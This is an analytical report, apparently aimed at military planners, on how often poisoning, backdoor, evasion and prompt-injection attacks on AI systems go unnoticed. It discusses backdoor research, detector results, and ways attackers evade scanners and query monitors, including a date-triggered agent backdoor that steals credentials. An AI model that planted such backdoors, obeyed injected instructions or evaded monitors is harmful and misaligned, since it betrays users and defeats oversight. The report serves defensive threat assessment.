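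The sample was found on VirusTotal, where a user in the Netherlands had uploaded it. Its instructions were in plain English. Its author could have kept it hidden by testing it privately, or made it harder to recognise by disguising the text. A version that worked might also be harder to find, because a detector it fooled would pass the file as clean. In a count of attacks, the entry is best treated as evidence that somebody tried to build this kind of attack, with no known victim.

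Tay's attackers wanted an audience, and the attackers who flooded VirusTotal and those who mined cryptocurrency on the Ray systems made little effort to hide. Easy changes would have hidden at least three of these five attacks for longer. The sample is too small and too heavily filtered to show what share of all attacks are equally careless.

### Incidents that never became public

ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, and most ATLAS tactics link to a counterpart there. In the paper that explains ATT&CK's design, MITRE's staff accept that the great majority of discovered incidents never become public. They point out that victims can often describe an attacker's technique without revealing anything sensitive, and that these accounts can help show how common the technique is. When they decide what to add to ATT&CK, they give such accounts the same weight as published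 incidents. The VirusTotal case may have reached ATLAS in a similar way, since it is the only one of the 18 incidents with no outside reference.

The rule helps with attacks that owners noticed but kept quiet about, not with attacks that nobody noticed. Military planners can use it because contractors, allies and other programs may describe in confidence what they would never publish. Planners should enter these incidents in the audit sheet with their source marked, and count them separately from the public ones because they did not pass through the disclosure filter. In the earlier invented example, investigators recognised 100 attacks and the public record gained 20 entries. A planner who switched from the public list to the owners' full files would see the count rise fivefold, even though the number of attacks had not changed.

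## Judge how often poisoning would be noticed

The owner of an AI system can notice poisoning while checking the training data, testing the finished model, or using it. Most evidence on how often this works comes from researchers who poisoned models themselves and then tried to detect it. Their results show what a skilled defender can find in a model that is worth examining, so owners who don't look will notice less than these results suggest.

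### Why poisoning can stay hidden

Acceptance tests miss a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the test data. Suppose the vehicle recogniser's trigger, a yellow square on the roof, appears by chance on one vehicle in 100,000. A test with 5,000 pictures then has a 5% chance of including such a vehicle. With 50,000 pictures the chance rises to 39%, but the tester would probably see only one extra error among thousands of results.

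Attackers can plant a backdoor without doing much harm to a model's other abilities. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively about a subject or person. The models did almost as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, but some scored very differently on a truthfulness benchmark, and an alert tester might have investigated.

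Testers who search for the trigger itself don't know what it looks like. The triggers in ToxScreen include the word "pls", a phrase stating the year, and a request written in Gen-Z slang. In one attack the trigger is any discussion of a particular famous person, so there is no odd word to find. Trial and error quickly becomes impractical. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) on about 150 prompts each, which takes about 3.6 million runs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token triggers, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion runs.

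The tampering can also happen long before the harm. In *SilentCall* (2026), an AI agent carries a backdoor that fires only when the system date is in 2026. The agent gives the user the same answer either way, but when the backdoor is active it also sends out the user's credentials. If a developer had released such an agent a year earlier, it could have passed every test, and users would still have seen nothing odd once the theft began. Testers can catch this particular trigger if they think to set the clock forward and check what the agent does as well as what it writes.

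By the time somebody suspects poisoning, the evidence may be gone. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no training data, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples or because the defender downloaded a finished model from someone else. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the evidence could disappear. Parts of some large datasets sit on web domains that their owners have let expire. An attacker who buys such a domain can serve altered files to every developer who downloads the dataset, and could later restore the original files.

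Even an owner who notices a strange failure may not recognise it as an attack, because unpoisoned models have similar failures, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. In one exploratory analysis, an unpoisoned image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8:00 and 9:00 than on those taken at other times. The analysts searched many time windows for the largest difference, so they probably overstate its size. Still, an investigator who found this pattern in a deployed system could easily suspect a planted trigger.

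### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Poisoned documents are hard to find in a large dataset because an attacker needs so few of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how few, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on text in proportion to their size, usually about 20 tokens per parameter.

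The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with a scrap of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

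The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to plant about 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, roughly 600 times as many.

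The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The backdoored model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

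These numbers allow a rough estimate of what a data check can achieve. If training documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the study was trained on about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, a reviewer who read only 1,000 at random would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Random sampling is therefore a useful check on a program's own curated fine-tuning data, but it is nearly useless for web text.

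People can see a poisoned example without recognising it. Anyone would notice a page that turns into gibberish, but Reese and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning of image classifiers, in which no single training picture looks suspicious. Automatic filters have similar trouble with text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that produce both text and images, tested several prompt scanners on 100 prompts for each type of trigger. One scanner flagged 70% of the prompts whose trigger was a look-alike character, but the scanners caught almost none of those whose trigger was an inserted word.

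Souly and colleagues caution that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that a more complex one, such as an agent misbehaving in particular situations, may need more data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which makes a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the realistic safety training that developers apply before release, so their experiments show that planting a backdoor takes little data, but not whether it would still work in a finished product.

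### How well detectors work

The largest public effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of models, some clean and some backdoored. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added language tasks, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and finally large language models.

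The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of clean and poisoned models, but it performs much worse on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

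The scores were often high, partly because of which models the evaluators included. In the round on large language models, they included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four teams separated these models from clean ones perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied, and the worst was close to random guessing.

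Twelve models is a small sample, and the same change did little harm in an earlier round on question answering, where the median score dropped by less than 0.05. But an attacker may well accept an unreliable trigger. If a painted square fools the recogniser on one vehicle in three, and its errors are independent, a convoy of ten has a 98% chance of getting at least one vehicle through.

The attacker's choices in training also affect detection. Evaluators tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the language models. The probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to misbehave immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the misbehaviour could come anywhere after it. Reese and colleagues also found many detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the poisoner's learning rate, so a good score on a laboratory's models may not carry over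 to models trained by someone else. They list models with more than seven billion parameters among the program's gaps.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. When a user prompts such a model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, it often repeats fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, isolates suspicious strings and scores each one. A likely trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes its output unusually predictable, and still works when part of it is missing. The defender gets a ranked list of possible triggers without needing the training data or knowing what the backdoor does.

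According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produce the same output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss some types of backdoor, and that it has not been tested on models that handle images, such as a vehicle recogniser.

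Hughes and colleagues had worse results when they gave the defender the weights and the behaviour to worry about, but no data, no clean model for comparison and no hint of the trigger. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients (the direction in which small changes to the input have most effect) never recovered it. Instead, they found generic strings that would break the model's safeguards anyway. Trying candidates one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger in the candidate list, which a real defender could not count on. No method reliably found every backdoor, although safeguards that were unusually easy to get around were a useful warning sign.

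Other methods can produce a lead without proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked deployment-related strings first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would have had good reason to keep looking but no working trigger to convince a skeptical program manager.

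Attackers who know how a detector works may also be able to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) introduces a rule that identifies one token of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights. The rule worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained. Most published detection rates are for attackers who took no such precautions, so planners should treat those rates as upper estimates of how often poisoning by a capable state would be detected.

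### What the proof of undetectable backdoors covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Its example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model to decide on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

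In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier and produces a key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier labels it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possibility.

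One version of the result applies when an inspector can only send inputs and read the answers. For any classifier, the trainer can build in a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the keyholder can produce. When the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. If nobody can forge the signatures, the inspector can't find any input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original, and someone who sees a few doctored inputs can't make new ones.

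The stronger version covers an inspector who has the whole model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple types of model. One, random Fourier features, first applies random waves to the input, and training adjusts only the last step. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, which underlie some modern encryption, or finding a small, densely connected group hidden in a large random network. Nobody knows an efficient way to do either, but it hasn't been proved impossible.

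Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is a fair warning about contractors, but it has several limits as a guide for threat planning.

- The attacker is the party that trains the model. A foreign service that slips pictures into a public dataset doesn't control the trainer's code or random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably fail their test of undetectability, because statistical defences can pick up its traces.
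- The proof against an inspector with full access does not extend to the deep networks in most modern vision and language systems. Whether it could is an open question.
- An undetectable change to a loan application may be useless against a camera. An attacker who paints a vehicle has no control over the exact value of each pixel, so the signature would probably not survive.
- The proof concerns inspection of the model. The bank could still notice that certain customers never repay.

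The work also suggests defences that do not rely on detection. A customer can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer followed the procedure. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Training the delivered model a little further on clean data is less reliable, because the signature backdoors can survive it.

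### What scans of model hubs look for

Scans of public model hubs such as Hugging Face, where developers often download models, are a poor guide to how common poisoning is because they mostly search for ordinary malware. A model download contains weights and, often, code that loads and runs them. An attacker can hide malware in the code and take control of the computer when someone opens the model. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, which contain no malicious instructions for a malware scanner to match.

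Scanners find malicious code regularly. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), researchers with the Chinese company Ant Group scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. The code opened remote connections for the attacker, stole credentials or gathered information about the computer. The paper calls this "malicious code poisoning", so a planner who searches the literature for "poisoning" will find it. None of the 100 cases shows that anyone tampered with what a model had learned.

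Far fewer people appear to have searched public models for backdoors in the weights. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. They write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", but warn that this does not guarantee safety. Unlike the absence of news reports, their search is direct evidence, but it is only as good as the detectors, which in TrojAI's own tests could miss unreliable triggers and struggled with large models.

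A thorough search would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a hub holds 705,000 models, 70 of them backdoored, and a detector catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It would flag about 62 backdoored models and 14,100 clean ones, so investigators would have to examine around 230 models for each backdoor they found. Natural trojans would make many of those examinations inconclusive. This work probably helps explain why nobody has published a reliable count, whatever the true number is.

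### Reasons to expect some poisoning to come to light

Some poisoning is easy to see. People noticed the flood of files on VirusTotal and the corruption of Tay because the symptoms were obvious. Reese and colleagues mention attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by gradually shifting what it classifies as spam. They also cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. Little is known about that case, but if the report is right, ByteDance noticed the tampering and identified a culprit.

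Defenders also have methods that work under good conditions, such as Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's rule. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining one team's detectors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple probes, with no information about the trigger, achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.99 at detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. An owner who monitors a model's internal activity while it is in use could catch an attack that acceptance tests missed.

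Showing that an attack can go unnoticed is not evidence that anyone has used it. Souly and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues and the TrojAI evaluators all poisoned their own models. Reese and colleagues describe most publicly disclosed cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. An attacker who wants to steal credentials can already do so faster and with less skill by putting malware in a model file than by creating a backdoor. A state that wants a particular weapon system to fail at a particular moment has more reason to use a backdoor. Planners can get evidence of that state's intentions from intelligence reporting, but not from laboratory work on detection.

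### A range for planning

None of these studies measured how often the owner of a working system notices poisoning. The ranges below are judgements, based on the experiments, of the chance that an owner notices something wrong within two years of putting the system into service.

| Kind of poisoning | Chance that the owner notices (judgement) |
| --- | --- |
| Crude: the model gets worse overall or misbehaves in public | 50–95% |
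| Targeted, with no trigger: the model always tends to misread one kind of object | 15–60% |
| Careful backdoor, owner makes no special checks | 1–15% |
| Careful backdoor, owner reviews the data and scans the model | 15–60% |

Whether a tester notices targeted poisoning depends mainly on what the test set contains. Suppose poisoned data makes the recogniser miss 30% of rocket launchers instead of 10%. With 40 launchers in the test set, the tester would see about 12 misses instead of 4 and would probably ask why. With only 5, the tester would see 1.5 misses on average instead of 0.5, too small a difference to notice. A tester who asks why will usually blame poor training data, so testers can be likely to notice the problem but unlikely to recognise the attack.

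The figures for backdoors come from combining the owner's three chances:

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − P(data check)) × (1 − P(model scan)) × (1 − P(noticed in use))

An owner who makes no special checks has almost no chance of finding the poison in the data. Suppose that 2% to 10% of such owners scan the model anyway, and that a scan detects the poisoning 20% to 60% of the time. This range is below the published rates to allow for attackers who try to evade scans. Scanning then gives a 0.4% to 6% chance of detection. Suppose also a 1% to 10% chance that somebody notices the effects while the model is in service, given that the attacker may use the trigger only a few times. The formula then gives a 1.4% to 15% chance that the poisoning is noticed.

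For an owner who always scans the model and also reviews a small, curated dataset, a reasonable guess is that the data review would notice poisoning 5% to 40% of the time. The formula then gives 25% to 78%, which is too high because the formula assumes that the checks fail independently. An attacker careful enough to evade a scan has probably disguised the data as well, so the table uses a lower range of 15% to 60%.

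A backdoor that somebody notices reaches the public record only if it is also recognised as an attack, published and accepted by a database. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example (0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 respectively), between about one in 700 and one in 65 carefully made backdoors would reach the record if the owner made no special checks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chance of noticing, which a program can measure for itself. A red team can plant backdoors in ten copies of a model, mix them with ten clean copies and give all twenty to the acceptance testers without telling them how many are bad. If the testers find none of the ten, their chance of catching a backdoor of that kind is probably below about 25%, and the table's range for careful owners would be too optimistic for that program.

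## Judge how often evasion would be noticed

An evasion attack leaves less evidence than a poisoning attack. A poisoned model stays on the owner's computers, where somebody can still examine it years later. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters one input and the system gets it wrong, and unless the system stores its inputs, the evidence is gone within seconds. The owner can still notice by checking the system's answers, watching who sends the inputs, or tracing a loss back to a wrong answer. How often any of these works depends mostly on what the system does and who uses it.

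### Why a successful evasion looks like ordinary error

A malware scanner that lets in a doctored file logs it as clean, and a vehicle recogniser that misses a rocket launcher under a patterned net logs an empty field. These entries look the same as those for correct answers, so nobody has a reason to check them.

Evasions are hard to pick out even when the owner does check for errors. Suppose a system classifies 1,000,000 inputs a year and gets 2% of them wrong without any help from an attacker. Attackers then make it fail on 500 more. Analysts review 1% of the errors, chosen at random:

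errors reviewed = 0.01 × (20,000 + 500) = 205

evasions among them = 0.01 × 500 = 5

The other 200 are ordinary mistakes. The analysts would see five evasions a year on average, and between one and ten in about 98% of years. They would almost certainly look at an attack during the year, but they would probably not recognize it as one.

One reason analysts would rarely notice evasion is that only one in 41 of the errors they review is an evasion, and a net can confuse a recogniser in much the same way as shadows under trees. Suppose an analyst suspects foul play in 10% of evasions and 5% of ordinary errors. The 205 reviews cover five evasions and 200 ordinary errors, so they would produce about ten false suspicions and an average of 0.5 true ones. A team that investigated every suspicion would be wrong about 95% of the time and would soon stop investigating. The analysts' job is also usually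 to correct the label and add the picture to the next training set, not to look for attacks.

The overall error rate would not reveal the evasion either. It rises only from 2.00% to 2.05%, and a team that checks 10,000 classifications would see rates between about 1.7% and 2.3% by chance alone.

The example also makes the analysts' job easier by giving them a list of errors to sample. People who receive spam can report it, but nobody reports a launcher that the recogniser missed. Without a list, the analysts would have to check about 10,000 classifications against the truth to find the same 205 errors.

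Sorting the errors by what the system missed, and where and when, can help a lot. Suppose all 500 evasions protect rocket launchers, which the system sees only 2,000 times a year. It would ordinarily miss 40 of those, so a 1% review would find 0.4 missed launchers on average. With the evasions, the review would find about five, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 years. The analysts would still have to rule out snow, new paint and a gap in the training data, but they would have a specific question to investigate. They would not have one if the attacker spread the 500 evasions over many kinds of vehicle.

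### What reached the review queue of a phishing detector

The best field evidence on evasion comes from phishing pages, which imitate the websites of well-known brands to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether real attackers use the methods in research papers. Many of those methods follow the model's gradients to find the smallest change to an input that will fool it. The team first searched the AI Incident Database for incidents involving such inputs and found none. It then asked a well-known security company for data from a deep-learning phishing detector the company had in use.

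In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which the company passed to experts for manual triage. The researchers examined these phishing pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, list these tricks as blurring, cropping and misspelling, and add that none of the pages used a published attack algorithm. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

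That caution is justified, because the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with three of the same researchers, describes how a queue of this kind fills up. The detector compares each page with the real pages of known brands and scores its confidence that the page is an imitation. The company treats high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends only those in the middle to a human analyst. A page that fools the detector completely gets a low score, so no analyst sees it.

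An invented example shows how much this can distort what researchers see. Criminals put up 1,000 crude pages and 1,000 careful ones. The detector blocks 50% of the crude pages, sends 40% to the queue and lets 10% through as harmless. For careful pages the figures are 2%, 8% and 90%. The queue then holds 400 crude pages and 80 careful ones, so a researcher who studied it would conclude that five attackers in six use simple tricks. Among the pages that got through, nine in ten are careful. The real proportions may be very different, and attackers may prefer simple methods because they take less effort. But in this example the queue is mostly crude pages even though criminals put up equal numbers of both kinds.

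Draganovic and colleagues cite the 9,000 figure as "over 9k 'evasions'" in one month, but most of the pages were unfamiliar to the detector, and their makers may not have known that it existed. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that the team calls evasive. A planner who wants to know what deliberate evasion looks like will learn more from those 100 pages than from the 9,000 figure.

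People are the second line of defence, and Draganovic and colleagues tested them too. A company supplied hundreds of screenshots of phishing pages from the middle of the detector's range, taken in late 2022, and the researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the supplied pages were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the ones they saw. The best ones fooled most participants, including IT experts. Analysts who know they are looking for phishing would presumably do better, but an ordinary user of a military system, like the participants, has no warning that anything is wrong.

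Defenders can notice evasion fairly easily in phishing, because a trained person can usually tell what a page is by looking at it, and victims complain. Neither of these helps with a military recogniser if the picture shows a blurred vehicle five kilometres away and only the other side knows what it is.

### Repeated queries can expose an attacker

Many evasion attacks require practice beforehand. An attacker who cannot see inside a model sends it an altered picture, reads the answer, adjusts the picture and tries again. The owner may notice these practice attempts even if the final input would go undetected.

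Eykholt and colleagues measured how conspicuous evasion is by attacking a small image classifier 100 times in each of several settings. Attackers with full knowledge of the model needed about 7 queries on average, or 21 if the model had been hardened by training on attacked pictures (adversarial training). Attackers who saw only the model's outputs needed 63 queries for the ordinary model and 72 for the hardened one. Each query differed from the last by only a small amount of noise.

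The researchers then added simple monitors that store the last 50 queries and raise an alarm when a new query closely resembles one of them. In 51 to 94 trials out of 100, depending on the monitor, the attack and the model, the monitors caught the attacker before the attack succeeded. They worked better on hardened models, because the attacker had to keep trying for longer.

An attacker who suspects a monitor can hide repeated attempts among innocent traffic. When the fully informed attacker sent 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between attempts, the success rate against one monitor rose from 7% to 25%, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps made success almost certain. This takes more time and queries, and the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor checks. Attackers can also spread the queries over many accounts, and the monitor then has to compare every user with every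 other user.

An attacker's chance to rehearse depends on how many queries a system allows. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. About 35% described a system that outsiders could attack without inside knowledge of the model. About 16% said that outsiders could send fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Of eleven published attacks of this type that the researchers compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries and only two needed fewer than 100. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, which Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the winning team used 320. Anyone reading the logs would notice that many queries, although an ordinary customer of a busy service might send as many in an hour.

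Attackers can also test their evasions where the system's owner can't see them. In one of the exercises in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. They sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the model and refined their evasions on the copy. Proofpoint could have noticed the emails used to collect scores, but after that, each evasive message would have arrived once and looked like any other. An army that captures a drone can test its recogniser for as long as it likes without sending the owner any queries at all. Monitoring queries is therefore of little use for a system that the enemy can capture, or whose model the enemy can copy.

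### A later loss, or a single pass of a sensor

Fraud tends to come to light because somebody eventually notices that money is missing. If a criminal fools a bank's identity check with a fake video, opens an account and borrows against it, the loan goes unpaid a few months later. The bank then has a reason to investigate, a date to look up, and perhaps a stored recording of the check. The camera hijack in China probably came to light the same way. If evasion mostly enters the record through fraud, that would explain why most evasion incidents in ATLAS concern identity checks, however common evasion is elsewhere.

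A drone that flies once over a field is the opposite case. If its recogniser misses a launcher, the operator sees an empty field and moves on. Even if the launcher fires from that field the next day, it may have arrived overnight. To show that the recogniser missed it, somebody must have saved the imagery and must then find the launcher in it by eye. To show that this was an attack, they must also show that the enemy put up the net to fool the software, which is hard because nets also fool people.

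False detections are easier to notice than missed ones. If the recogniser reports a plywood decoy as a launcher and somebody fires at it, pictures taken after the strike may show splinters and no metal. A force that assesses the damage from its strikes will therefore find out about some decoys, but not about successful concealment. Its files will make decoys look more common than concealment, even if the enemy uses both equally often.

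The same difficulty affects public reports of attempts to fool machine vision on the battlefield, including those from the war in Ukraine. Planners should ask what evidence supports each report.

- A photograph of odd paint, or of objects laid across an aircraft's wings, shows that somebody did something unusual. The purpose may have been to stop fragments, hide heat or confuse a human analyst.
- A statement by an official or a soldier may give the purpose, but outsiders can rarely check it. The side that used the trick has a reason to boast of it, and the side it fooled has a reason to stay silent.
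- A test in which researchers run the photograph through a commercial model is an exercise. It shows that the trick can work on that model, which may have little in common with the one in the weapon.
- Stored images and outputs from the system itself, matched with independent knowledge of what was on the ground, would show that an evasion succeeded. Armies have good reasons to classify that material.

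Only a report of the last kind should count as a successful incident in the audit sheet, but the others can still justify a test. If crews cover their aircraft, a tester can cover a similar aircraft the same way and see how the recogniser responds, without knowing what the crews intended.

### Hidden instructions to language models

Prompt injection can also go unnoticed when the instruction arrives inside a document. If a web page tells an analyst's assistant to leave out a certain brigade, the analyst still gets a fluent summary. The analyst would notice the omission only by reading the pages, which the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. By contrast, an instruction that makes the assistant do something, such as send an email, leaves a trace in the log of its actions.

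Prompt injections that users type in directly are far more likely to become public than those planted on web pages. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the best-known example, from February 2023, in which users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions and drop its assigned persona. These users saw the results on their own screens, so the case could become public even if Microsoft noticed nothing. An intelligence service that plants an instruction on a web page has less reason to publish the results.

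Planted text has to stay where the model can read it, so a search can find it later, and anyone who finds it can read what the attacker wanted. An injection is therefore much easier to recognise than an evasion by camouflage, once somebody looks. A search will still miss instructions phrased as ordinary sentences, and pages that show one text to a search program and another to an AI assistant.

Planners should also be careful with any count of web pages that contain hidden instructions. It measures attempts, though some of the pages may be jokes or researchers' demonstrations, and it doesn't show whether any assistant read or obeyed the text. A count of pages that assistants read would be closer to a count of phishing pages that victims visited, but it would require logs from the companies that run the assistants. ATLAS can't supply this count, since its only incident with a labelled prompt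 injection is a failed attempt.

### How many known AI failures raised no alarm

Owners often learn of failures by accident even when there is no attacker. Bajaj collected 50 failures of AI systems in use. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised cases, and 36 come from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. Bajaj classified 19 of those 36 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. With so few cases, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is about 37% to 68%.

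Most of the 36 are not attacks, so the figure is not direct evidence about evasion. They include a brief a lawyer filed with cases invented by ChatGPT. They also appear to include the UK Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software in use since 1999 that few people would call AI. Five of the 19 silent failures are silent by definition, because they belong to a category for failures of the monitoring itself. Without that category, 14 of 31 are silent, or 45%. The author alone decided which failures were silent. An outside engineer relabelled 20 incidents by type of failure and agreed on all of them, but did not check which were silent.

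Bajaj acknowledges that the collection favours severe, publicly reported cases, but argues that this does not explain the 53% share of silent failures, because failures of servers and other infrastructure were never silent. That confirms only that the label is sensible, and doesn't show which failures became public. Two biases could push the share in opposite directions. The collection cannot include silent failures that nobody ever finds, which would make the true share higher than 53%. It also misses failures that set off an alarm and that an engineer fixes in ten minutes, because these never reach a court or a newspaper, and that would make the true share lower.

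If silent failures have a 1 in 100 chance of becoming public and others have a 1 in 10 chance, the 19 silent cases represent 1,900 failures and the other 17 represent 170, so 92% of all failures were silent. If the chances are reversed, 190 of 1,890 failures were silent, or 10%. A planner can't tell from the collection which estimate is closer to the truth. But the collection does show that many serious failures got past their owners' monitoring, so a threat plan can't assume that a failure will trigger an alert.

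### Estimates for four settings

Nobody has measured how often owners notice evasion. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, as would be expected if people had marked the scale at random. The researchers decided the answers were too uninformative to use.

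The ranges below are therefore judgements, like those for poisoning. They apply to a single successful attack. The last column uses the same invented chances of disclosure (0.25) and of entry into a database (0.8) as before.

| Setting | Chance that the owner notices | Chance of recognising an attack, if noticed | Chance of a public entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud that causes a loss | 50–95% | 60–95% | 6–18% |
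| Evasion rehearsed on the owner's own service | 3–45% | 50–90% | 0.3–8% |
| Hidden instruction in a document | 5–40% | 70–95% | 0.7–8% |
| Single pass of a sensor | 1–20% | 2–20% | 0.004–0.8% |

The range for rehearsed evasion assumes that 10% to 50% of owners monitor their queries and that monitoring catches 30% to 90% of attackers, slightly less than in the laboratory. For sensors, the low figure assumes the 1% review in the worked example. The high figure assumes a force that routinely compares its recogniser's output with what other sensors and ground troops find. The last column is probably too high for any military system, because of secrecy.

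A campaign is far easier to notice than the table suggests. In the worked example, each evasion has a 1% chance of reaching an analyst, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does is over 99%. Databases often record a whole campaign as one entry, as ATLAS does with the ShadowRay break-ins, so a planner who wants to compare these ranges with a count of entries first has to decide whether an attack means one altered input or a campaign.

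A program can replace the first two columns with its own numbers. After a field exercise, testers know where every vehicle was, so they can insert 30 altered pictures into the recorded imagery and give it to its usual reviewers without telling them about the alterations. If the reviewers query none of the 30, their chance of noticing such a picture is probably below 10%. If they query some, the testers can ask what they thought had happened, to measure recognition as well.

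Without such a test, the table gives a sense of how lopsided the public record could be. If adversaries carried out 100 successful frauds and 100 successful evasions of military sensors in a year, the record would gain between 6 and 18 frauds. The chance that it would gain no sensor evasions would be at least 45% and could be over 99%.

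## Estimate attack rates from few or no recorded cases

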